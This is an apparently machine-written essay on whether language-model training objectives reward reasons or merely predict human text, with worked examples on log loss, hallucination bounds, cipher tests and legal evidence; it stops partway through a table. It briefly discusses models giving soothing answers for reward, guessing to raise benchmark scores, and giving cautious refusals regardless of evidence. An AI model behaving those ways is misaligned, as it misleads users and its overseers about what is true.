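# Replacing the Prediction of Human Text with Training Objectives That Track Reasons

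## Predicting text, and what is meant by a reason

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers build one by collecting a very large amount of writing and adjusting the program until it gives high probability to what people wrote. This training goal is called the prediction objective, and the chatbots and coding assistants now in wide use start from it. The objective does not measure whether text is true or sensible, so a model scores well by matching what people write, including false claims and claims they copied without checking. The proposal is therefore to replace the objective with one that tracks reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of a claim or an action. Whether this is possible depends on what the present training does and on what a reason is.

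### How developers train a language model

Language models do not operate on words directly. They operate on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list, some of them whole words and some fragments. The list for GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, breaks "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out. In the older GPT-3, "940" was one token and "941" was two, which helps to explain why such models stumbled over arithmetic. Given the tokens so far, a language model computes a probability for every token that might follow:

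P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the program should assign most of the probability to "be". To generate text, it picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs again.

The model is a network of adjustable numbers, billions of them in current systems. They start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the writer wrote something false, a model that had put its probability on the true sentence gets a larger penalty than one that predicted the false sentence.

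This long first stage, pre-training, yields a base model. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a base model as a completion engine, good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model treats an instruction as just more text to complete. If a user types in a request for a soup recipe, the model may continue with a request for a bread recipe, because lists of requests are common on the web.

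Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers gather prompts with good responses and train the model on them, usually with the same penalty as before, so that only the text changes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The scores may be based on human judgments, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where reviewers rank responses and a second model learns to assign scores that fit their rankings. They may also come from checking the result, such as whether a sum is right, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these verifiable rewards. All this later training is called post-training, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its purpose as adapting the base model to a "downstream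 task or purpose".

A recent family of models, whose developers published nearly everything about them, gives an idea of how training is divided between text prediction and later stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pre-trained their largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. They then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage they call mid-training. Next they used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, in search and tool use among other things, with a verifier scoring the outcomes. They merged the five into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning. Introductory accounts usually put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the order is a matter of choice. The mid-training text already contained instructions and records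 of AI agents at work, which blurs the line between a base model and a post-trained one.

The team's data pipelines also produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training text, much of it rewrites and worked solutions. "What people wrote" is therefore only roughly the right description of what such a model is trained to predict. The objective is still the same, because the model is scored on how well it predicts the text in its corpus, whatever the source.

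Many current systems also generate text before their answer or prediction, which is called a rationale, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how two systems responded to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. One answered "sugar cube" at once and only then explained the answer, line by line. The other generated a rationale first, considering a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on a coffee bean.

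Describing a language model as only predicting tokens does not show that it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this inference the redescription fallacy and compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. The 2026 survey rejects the inference because fine-tuning optimises the model for other functions, and because the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Both grounds seem sound, but the training objective is still open to criticism, because what it rewards is a separate question from what the trained model can do, and only tests on the model can settle the latter.

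### Kinds of reason

Reasons can be evidential, practical or explanatory. For example, a mechanic tells a car's owner that her brake pads need replacing. His gauge reads two millimetres, which is an evidential reason because it counts in favour of the claim that the pads are worn. The owner is about to drive down a mountain road, and a car with worn pads stops late. These facts are a practical reason because they count in favour of fitting new pads. The garage also docks the pay of any mechanic who misses a monthly sales target, and this one is a sale short. The target may well explain why he spoke up. If so, it is an explanatory reason for his remark, though it has no bearing on the state of the pads.

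The operative reason is the consideration that actually produced the remark. It was the gauge reading if the mechanic would have kept quiet at eight millimetres, and the sales target if he would have said the same at any reading. Either way, he will probably give the owner the gauge reading as his reason. This stated reason can be true and good evidence even if it did not produce the remark.

Philosophers make much the same distinctions under other names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* begins with normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons, which are the reasons someone acts on (also called "operative reasons", among other terms). In its example of a government that taxes sugary drinks, a fall in child obesity favours the tax and may be why ministers impose it, but they may also impose it because some of them own shares in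 a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Explanatory reasons are a separate category, because what explains an action may not be a consideration the person acts on. Othello's jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but the consideration he acts on is that she has been unfaithful, which is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mentions a broader usage, in which anything that features in an explanation of anything counts as an explanatory reason. This sense is more useful for written text, because a sentence may appear on a web page because a template put it there, without any person having a reason for that occurrence.

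"Operative reason" needs some adjusting before it fits a language model. A person's motivating reason is something the person takes to favour the act, and whether a model takes anything to favour anything is in dispute. We can leave that open and ask which consideration, in the prompt or in what the model retains from training, caused the output to be what it was. The line-by-line defence of the sugar-cube answer came after the answer, so the written defence cannot have produced it, although the points it lists might have played a part earlier, inside the network. A rationale comes before the answer and so could affect it, but whether it does needs to be investigated.

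A stronger reason can also defeat a weaker one. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to, and the stronger one wins. Evidence can be defeated in a similar way. If the mechanic's gauge turns out to be faulty, its reading no longer supports anything. If a better instrument shows eight millimetres, the first reading still counts for a little, but the second outweighs it. New information of either kind is called a defeater.

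Philosophers disagree about whether reasons depend on the facts or on what someone knows. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, ties reasons to facts and rationality to beliefs. On his view, a guest who wrongly thinks his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. In a case from Bernard Williams, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks like one. Perspectivists hold that he does have a reason to drink it, given what he reasonably believes. A model that has only texts to go on is often in this man's position. Parfit's standard is the right one for judging whether the model's answer is true, but it is fairer to judge how well the model handles reasons by what the considerations available to it support, since no learner can respond to a fact that left no trace in anything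 it was given.

Philosophers also dispute whether the benefits of holding a belief can be a reason to hold it. In *Hieronymi, The wrong kind of reason*, Gava sets out for students an example from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi. The butler wanted revenge, which is a reason to believe him guilty. Now suppose that a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly to his guilt, and you are a terrible liar. Believing him guilty would save your life. In *Reasons for Belief, Reasons for Action, the Aim of Belief*, Whiting (2013) holds that people treat something as a reason to believe a claim only if it seems to them to be evidence for it. In *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, Lee (2024) counts Parfit among those who deny that practical reasons for belief exist, and argues that such philosophers can still face a genuine dilemma when epistemic and practical rationality conflict.

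Designers of a training objective don't have to resolve this, but they do have to distinguish the two kinds of consideration. A reward for answers that users find soothing works rather like the mob, in that it creates an incentive to give an answer without providing evidence that the answer is true.

### Expecting a sentence, believing it, acting on it

There is excellent reason to expect that a newspaper horoscope will promise somebody a good week for travel. This is no reason to believe that the week will be good for travel, and no reason to book a ticket. The evidence in this case is evidence for a claim about the newspaper. Write X for what the sentence states, and there are two quantities to keep apart:

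P(the next text states X | the text so far)

P(X is true | the text so far)

The prediction objective trains a model to estimate the first number, which need not equal the second. Neither number alone is enough to decide what to do, because that also depends on what is at stake.

Millière and Buckner (2024) write that models trained in this way have "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language". They present this as a consequence of how the task is set up, not as an experimental result, and as such it is hard to dispute. But the training can still reward accuracy, since people often write things because they are true. When a careful surveyor notes down the length of a beam, the actual length is the best available guide to what she will write, so a model that could work it out from the rest of her notes would predict her entry better. Training therefore rewards getting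 the facts right where the truth explains the writing, and getting the copying or the sales target right where one of those explains it.

The two quantities are also connected because the surveyor's having written X is some evidence for X. The same fact can support both an expectation about a text and a claim about the world, but support one much more strongly than the other. Post-training on human rankings replaces the question of what a writer would put next with the question of which response reviewers would prefer. This is closer to what users want, but the difference remains because the new question is also about people.

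### Ten texts about a bridge

To illustrate the difference, suppose ten people each write a short text on whether a bridge can bear a loaded lorry. Seven write that it can, all having copied the answer from the same notice without checking it. The other three write that it cannot, and each took a separate measurement, so an error by one would not affect the others.

If the writer of an eleventh text is like the earlier ten, that text will probably be another "yes". A model that ignored the writers' habit of copying would predict worse.

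Whether the bridge will hold is a different question. Seven of the texts derive from one notice, and a reader who can see this should count the notice once and weigh it against three measurements. Which side deserves more weight depends on how reliable each source is. A notice that an engineer put up after a load test might deserve more weight than measurements by three amateurs with improvised equipment. But copies of the notice add no further evidence, however many there are.

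The lorry driver has good reason to take the detour even if he thinks the bridge will probably hold, because the detour adds only an hour and a collapse could kill him.

The case can also include defeaters. If the notice dates from before a flood that damaged one of the piers, all seven copies lose their support. If the three measurers borrowed the same faulty gauge, their measurements were not independent. A model that answers "no" may do so because of the measurements, or because its post-training rewarded cautious replies to anything that sounded dangerous, and the answer alone does not show which.

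### Three questions

A learner is reason-sensitive if its outputs follow the reasons themselves rather than what usually accompanies them, change when a reason is defeated, and come from the reasons it cites. For example, it would respond to measurements, and not merely to the wording that tends to go with them. This definition needs further work before it can serve as a test that a person or a machine could pass or fail.

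A separate question is whether a descriptive learner can be subject to norms. A descriptive learner is a system trained to reproduce what people in fact say or do, and the clearest example is a base model. A norm is a standard by which an output can be wrong even when it matches what people usually say. By the norm of truth, "the bridge will hold" is wrong if the bridge gives way, however many people repeated the sentence. Anyone can apply such a standard to a model from outside, as they can to a thermometer. The contested question is whether training on descriptions could ever enable the learner itself to grasp the difference between what people say and what is right.

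If norms are needed, there is still the question of whether they must appear in the training objective. A developer could reward true answers, reward steps that a checker can verify, or write out rules. A developer could also keep the prediction objective and change the texts, for instance by deleting six of the seven copies. Answering either of the other questions does not settle this one. A learner might pick up a norm from texts in which people correct one another, even if the objective does not include the norm. An objective that includes truth may still produce a learner that has only learned what the checker accepts.

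## What the prediction objective rewards

Log loss has a definite minimum, and a few lines of algebra show which model reaches it. Fix a context, meaning the text so far. Let p(x) be the share of times that x comes next in that context, across the writing the model trains on, and let q(x) be the probability the model gives to x. Whenever x comes next, the model incurs a loss of −log q(x), so its average loss is

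−Σ p(x) log q(x)

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, use the field's usual name for this, the cross-entropy. It equals the sum of two terms, H(p) + D(p‖q), where

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

H(p), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the writing is and does not depend on the model. D(p‖q), the divergence of the model from the text, is never negative. Since log z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, −D(p‖q) is at most Σ [q(x) − p(x)], which cannot exceed zero because probabilities sum to one. The divergence is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every x. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional frequencies of the text, regardless of why the writers wrote what they did.

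In the bridge example, seven writers copied "yes" from one notice and three measurers wrote "no". If the eleventh writer resembles these ten, "yes" has a frequency of 0.7, and a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The evidence better supports a probability of 1/17 that the bridge will hold, if the notice counts once, each source is right four times in five, and the odds were even beforehand. But a model that gives "yes" a probability of 1/17 has a higher average loss, 0.7 × 2.833 + 0.3 × 0.061 = 2.00 nats.

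| Probability given to "yes" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 1/17 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The better estimate of the bridge's strength has more than three times the loss of the best estimate of the next text, because the loss depends only on what the eleventh writer wrote. Strongly favoring the majority's answer also gives a high loss (last row).

These frequencies depend on the context, however. If the eleventh text opens with "I put a gauge on the main beam this morning", its writer is probably not a copier, and a model that shifts its probability towards "no" will have a lower loss than one that stays at 0.7. So the objective rewards distinguishing measurers from copiers when the text so far indicates which one the writer is.

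### Why good prediction might require understanding

Most contexts don't recur often enough for a program to predict the next word by counting what followed them before. A list of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of twenty, so a page of new writing soon contains a sequence that appears in no earlier text. Shorter sequences recur more often, but counting over them loses too much information. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two sentences. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so if they are equally common, any trigram model gets at least half the endings wrong. A better predictor has to keep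 track of whom the sentence is about.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, applied the same idea to whole books in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. The better a model predicts that name, he argued, the better it must understand the plot and the clues. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, he added that the statistics of text come from people who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a model can deduce all of these from predicting what they write.

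Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a harder case in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A physics student asks an experienced professor a question, and the professor thinks silently before giving a new answer. To predict the answer, a model has to predict the silent thoughts, which depend on how the professor understands the question and on what he knows. A model that could do this reliably would be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

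The argument's two premises are that low loss on new contexts requires some way of working out what a writer will say, and that what a writer says often depends on what he knows and how he reasons. Both are plausible, and there is small-scale experimental support. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in the board game Othello, using game records that listed only the moves. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers found a representation of the pieces on the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

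The professor's case assumes that the model predicts his answer, but how strongly training rewards that ability is a separate question. Suppose the detective novel has eight suspects and runs to 100,000 tokens. A model that gives the culprit a probability of 0.9, instead of one in eight, saves about 2 nats on that token, or 0.00002 nats per token over the book. Understanding the plot would also help the model predict other passages. But a model can also reduce its loss by learning where commas go, or that crime writers like to pick the least likely suspect. Gomes and Shyam point out that known regularities predict how the loss will fall as models and datasets grow, but not how well the models will do on tests of reasoning.

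The professor is good at physics, but suppose a model is given the transcript of a real investigation in which the inspector arrests the wrong man. To predict the name he will announce, the model has to follow his reasoning, including the mistake. Its loss would be higher if it worked out the real culprit and predicted that name. Similarly, knowing the mechanic's sales target helps a model predict what he tells customers.

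So the argument gives good grounds for expecting a strong predictor to model writers' reasons, including explanatory reasons the writers would not admit to, but no grounds for expecting it to endorse them. Endorsing them would mean producing a claim because the considerations in its favour are good. A model that can follow both the inspector and the physicist may well have what it needs to tell good reasoning from bad, and later training might draw on that. But the prediction objective rewards using the distinction only where it helps predict the text.

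Sutskever conceded much of this. He told Huang that pre-training does not specify the behaviour developers want, and that they have to communicate it through further training. He suggested to Patel that one might simply ask a model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. That could work, but the corpus contains nothing by this imaginary person, so training provided no check on the extrapolation. By November 2025, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he was saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that it is very hard to understand how they rely on their pre-training data. He was criticising current training as a whole, including reinforcement learning.

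### Falsehoods that people repeat

If a model gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies of its training text, then better predictors should be better at reproducing popular errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to test this. The questions cover subjects such as health, law and superstition, and are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high likelihood on the text the model trained on. The researchers tried one batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 drawing on that experience, but didn't test them.

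The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access scored 94%. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

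Part of this pattern arose because the smaller models gave less informative answers, which had fewer chances to be wrong. Lin and colleagues counted even "No comment" as truthful. The odd phrasing of the questions might also have confused the larger models, but the larger models did better when Lin and colleagues asked questions of the same form that did not touch on misconceptions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, accordingly classes the result as unwanted imitation.

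These models are old, and their scores are only of historical interest. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The experiment still supports the claim that a model trained on prediction can give a false answer because its training succeeded. GPT-3 also got 1241 × 123 wrong, but its training had not taught it the wrong product, and a better predictor would have made that mistake less often.

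### Errors in the absence of false text

A base model would still produce falsehoods even if its training corpus contained none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that this should happen in models that predict text well. Kalai and colleagues have since proved a more general theorem, which links generating errors to the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or not.

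They divide plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the corpus contains only valid texts. The classification test draws half its items from the corpus and half at random from E. The model's own probabilities do the classifying, and an item passes as valid if the model gives it more than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem states that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

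Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's outputs above the threshold and the share of corpus texts above it.

Both kinds of classifier mistake imply that the model generates errors. If the classifier labels an error as valid, the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E| and will generate it that often. If the classifier rejects valid texts, their probabilities are at or below this threshold. A calibrated model gives the texts in that range about as much total probability as the corpus does. The valid texts there get at most 1/|E| each, and so at most |V|/|E| together. The rest must fall on errors.

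For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. Log loss also keeps δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss, and training tends to find such simple improvements. That leaves roughly "twice the misclassification rate", which is high for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays.

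For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new.

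The theorem leaves room for some systems to avoid such errors. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never makes one, but it models text very poorly. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of an error-free corpus would also make none, but it would need an impossibly large corpus to do so. The errors arise in models between these two extremes, which include every actual base model. Even when nothing in the corpus favours one date over another, a model lowers its log loss by spreading probability over dates, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give a date.

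Switching to another objective does not necessarily fix this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that a model benefits from answering only when its confidence is above t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

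### Exact rules and likely sentences

A cipher allows a more direct test of whether outputs follow reasons. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". The coded text and the size of the shift determine the message, so how often people write such a message should not affect a model's answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that it would, because of how language models learn. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks of this general kind, varying how common the task was and how probable the input and the correct output were.

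GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was improbable. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% for probable answers to 53% for improbable ones. GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. A cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet is over a hundred times more common on the internet than one that shifts each letter 12 places, because people use it to hide spoilers and punchlines. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The probability of the input had a weaker effect. When encoding messages, GPT-4 scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones.

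As *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) points out, every shift calls for the same abilities, so a model that had learned the rule should do about equally well on all of them. GPT-4 was evidently influenced by whether an answer reads like ordinary writing, as correct answers usually do. This tendency is reasonable in a system that decodes imperfectly, because most messages that people encode are sensible sentences, and leaning towards a sensible one will often correct a mistake. It causes errors when the message really is improbable. The experiments do not separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because a learner trained on the same texts in some other way would still have had more practice with shifts of 13 than with other shifts.

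Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems narrows these gaps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained to generate a long rationale before answering. The preview scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks, while older models had shown large differences on at least some of them. But its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 47% for the least probable to 92% for the most probable.

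The even scores on common and rare tasks may have been partly a ceiling effect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better on shifts of 13 than on shifts of 12 when the messages were less probable. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it generated far more tokens with second letters. McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The model might drift towards probable text while it generates the rationale, or it might favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

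Later evidence is patchier. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions that spell out a strategy for a task. On shift ciphers, the method helped more with uncommon shifts, perhaps because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. It also helped some weaker reasoning models, including o3-mini on its low setting. This suggests that performance was still uneven in models from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the original tests on the leading models of 2026, which may well score almost perfectly on all but the hardest versions. The results so far show that an influence from pre-training can survive later training for something else, but how much of it remains in current systems is unknown.

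### What the objective leaves open

The prediction objective defines success without determining how a model achieves it. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, but someone working through a sum is usually not thinking about either. Alexander also holds that brains learn largely by predicting the next sensory input, but his distinction between what shaped a system and what happens inside it does not depend on this theory.

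One of his examples is a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents its place in the line as a position on a winding curve in a six-dimensional space, and makes the necessary comparisons by rotating such curves. No one would have expected this mechanism from the definition of log loss, which also doesn't guarantee that the mechanism will be sound, as GPT-4's decoding shows.

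Nanda and colleagues (2023) observed a network change from one mechanism to another as it was trained on addition modulo 113, in which a total that reaches 113 starts again from zero, like the hours on a clock. The network soon had almost no error on the sums in its training set, but for a long time it did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Then its error on the unseen sums dropped to almost nothing as well. The researchers analysed the trained network and found that it converted numbers into angles and added them as rotations around a circle, so that full turns made no difference to the answer. This method is general, and it gives the right answer because it follows the structure of modular addition.

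The example favours prediction, because every sum in the data was correct and so the next token was always the true answer. In most human writing, the next token can differ from the true answer, as it does in the bridge example. Even with correct sums, the network could score nearly perfectly on the training examples using either the memorised table or the algorithm, and finding out which it used required testing it on unseen sums and examining its internals.

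## What it takes to respond to a reason

### The spectator at the rodeo

In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 got in without paying. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about any particular spectator. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. On these facts the probability that A did not pay is 0.501, and civil courts decide on the balance of probability, so it looks as though the organisers should win. Cohen thought this manifestly unjust. The same reasoning would work against every other spectator, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admissions when 499 people had already paid.

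The gatecrasher case matters here because many people doubt language models on similar grounds. They suspect that a model has learned what is usual, and that what is usual is no reason to believe anything about the particular case at hand. If the gatecrasher case shows that a probability can never be a reason, then no system that works with probabilities can respond to reasons, whatever its training objective.

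The same trouble arises when the margin is wide. Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* describes a riot in which 100 people each carry a television out of a shop, though the shop sold only one. The police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. The probability that he stole it is 0.99, yet Smith holds that a court would do Joe a serious wrong by convicting him, and that a neighbour who merely believed him a thief would wrong him too. Courts do accept less reliable evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two kinds of evidence that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. One is identification by a witness who is right about 70% of the time, and the other is the company's ownership of 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will generally rely on the witness but not on the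 market share, although the risk of error is the same.

Enoch and his co-authors explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have found against Blue Bus, but the market share would still have been 70%. They find the same pattern in lotteries. Someone with a one-in-a-million ticket does not know that it has lost until the draw is published. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint means they have the same one-in-a-million risk of being wrong.

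Smith gives two counterexamples to show that sensitivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for evidence a court may rely on. In the first, the witness has a grudge and would have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw, but the bus happened to be theirs. Her testimony is not sensitive, yet a court that has no sign of the grudge may rely on it. In the second, Joe stole a television on impulse when he saw the looting. If he had not stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and there would have been no statistical case against him. The statistical evidence is therefore sensitive, but convicting him on it is still wrong. A court also cannot tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty, which makes sensitivity useless as a standard of proof.

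Smith's alternative is normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given the evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If the witness was wrong about the bus, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied, she hallucinated, or another company's bus carried the Blue Bus logo. If A turns out to have paid, no explanation is needed, because 499 people did. Enoch and colleagues think Smith's idea has some merit but find the notion of "calling for explanation" too obscure to settle the matter. Smith himself discusses another problem. A match between a crime-scene sample and one profile in a DNA database may leave only a minute chance of error, but a coincidental match would not obviously need a special explanation, so his standard seems to rule out convictions that some courts have based on a match alone.

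### Frequencies as evidence

A Bayesian, who represents degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them on evidence, will object that frequencies are evidence too. Suppose a witness who identifies buses correctly seven times in ten, whichever company owns them, says that the bus was a Blue Bus. If the company owns half the buses, the probability that she is right is 0.7. If it owns a tenth of them, the odds are 1/9 × 7/3, or 7 to 27, and the probability falls to 0.21. If it owns 70%, the probability rises to 0.84. A court that listened to the witness and ignored the market share would commit the base rate fallacy, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). Smith allows for this too. He notes that evidence can give normic support to a claim that remains fairly improbable, and he proposes his standard as an addition to a probability threshold.

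Some probabilists try to explain why the rodeo figure should still carry no weight. They argue that the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if A did not pay divided by its probability if he did, is one, since the organisers could present the same figure against anybody. According to the encyclopedia, Christian Dahlman replied that on plausible assumptions the ratio is well above one. This could happen if, for example, there were two rodeos with 1,000 spectators each, with 501 gatecrashers at the first and one at the second. A gatecrasher would almost certainly be at the first rodeo (501 chances in 502), while someone who paid would be there with a probability of only 499/1498, or about one in three. Finding A at the first rodeo would therefore favour the claim that he did not pay by about three to one.

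Another reply is that a verdict should not rest on a probability that is so easily changed. If one witness who is right nine times in ten said that she saw A pay, the probability of non-payment would fall from 0.501 to 0.10. But the case stipulates that there is no further evidence, and a guarantee that none will turn up does not make the verdict any more acceptable.

It is also unclear how much weight the intuition about A deserves. Enoch and colleagues themselves conclude that the law should not care about knowledge for its own sake. They argue that it would be a kind of fetishism to choose, for one's children, a legal system whose courts convict only on knowledge over one that convicts fewer innocent people. They justify the reluctance to use bare statistics by its effect on incentives. If courts found against every spectator, paying for admission would protect nobody from being sued.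 Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further, arguing that concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, defends liability on statistics alone in some civil cases, where several companies might have caused an injury and refusing to choose among them would wrong the victim.

The gatecrasher case therefore shows at most that a frequency is not enough for a verdict. The 501 in 1,000 is a frequency of non-payment, and it bears weakly on whether A paid. Log loss fits the frequency with which people say something, such as the seven texts in ten that copied "yes" from one notice. Both figures are probabilities, which is no objection to either, but only the first concerns the fact in dispute. This fits the argument in *Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) that a legal standard of proof can be a threshold of probability,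 but that arriving at the right probability takes causal analysis as well as statistics. A learner that computes probabilities can then respond to reasons, provided that they are probabilities of the claims themselves and that they change with whatever supports those claims.

### Three tests

Smith's complaint that a court cannot see whether evidence is sensitive has less force for a language model, because a researcher can run the model again on a text with one fact altered, while nobody can rerun the accident with a different bus. The output should depend on the considerations in the text, though, not on the truth itself. Similarly, a juror who believes an honest-looking liar has responded properly to the testimony she had.

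The *separation test* checks whether the output follows the reason when the reason appears without its usual accompanying features, or those features appear without the reason. Suppose that texts reporting a dangerous sag in a bridge's main beam usually also contain engineering vocabulary. A learner that relies on the sag and one that relies on the vocabulary will give the same answers on ordinary texts. They will differ on a child's letter mentioning that the beam sagged by a hand's breadth under a small van, and on a page of engineering prose in which every reading is normal. A learner passes if its answer follows the sag in both cases. The cipher experiments by McCoy and colleagues were separation tests, and GPT-4 partly failed them because it did much worse on improbable messages.

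The *defeat test* checks whether the output changes when new information defeats the reason. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons for the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which break the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Smith gives examples of both without using the terms. A second witness rebuts the first if she denies that the bus was a Blue Bus. The first witness undercuts her own testimony if she admits under cross-examination that she is prone to colour hallucinations. Smith adds that some testimony comes with a standing defeater, such as that of a defendant who speaks in his own favour. He has an interest in being believed, so his word supports nothing until something else removes the doubt this raises. Defeaters can be defeated in turn, and John Horty has built a formal logic of reasons around such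 structures.

The size of the change matters too. Under the earlier assumptions about the bridge, including that each source is right four times in five, new information should move the probability as follows.

| What the reader learns | Probability that the bridge will hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1/17, about 0.06 |
| The notice dates from before the flood | 1/65, about 0.02 |
| The measurers shared one gauge, and it was broken | 4/5, or 0.80 |
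| The story about the shared gauge was false | 1/17 again |

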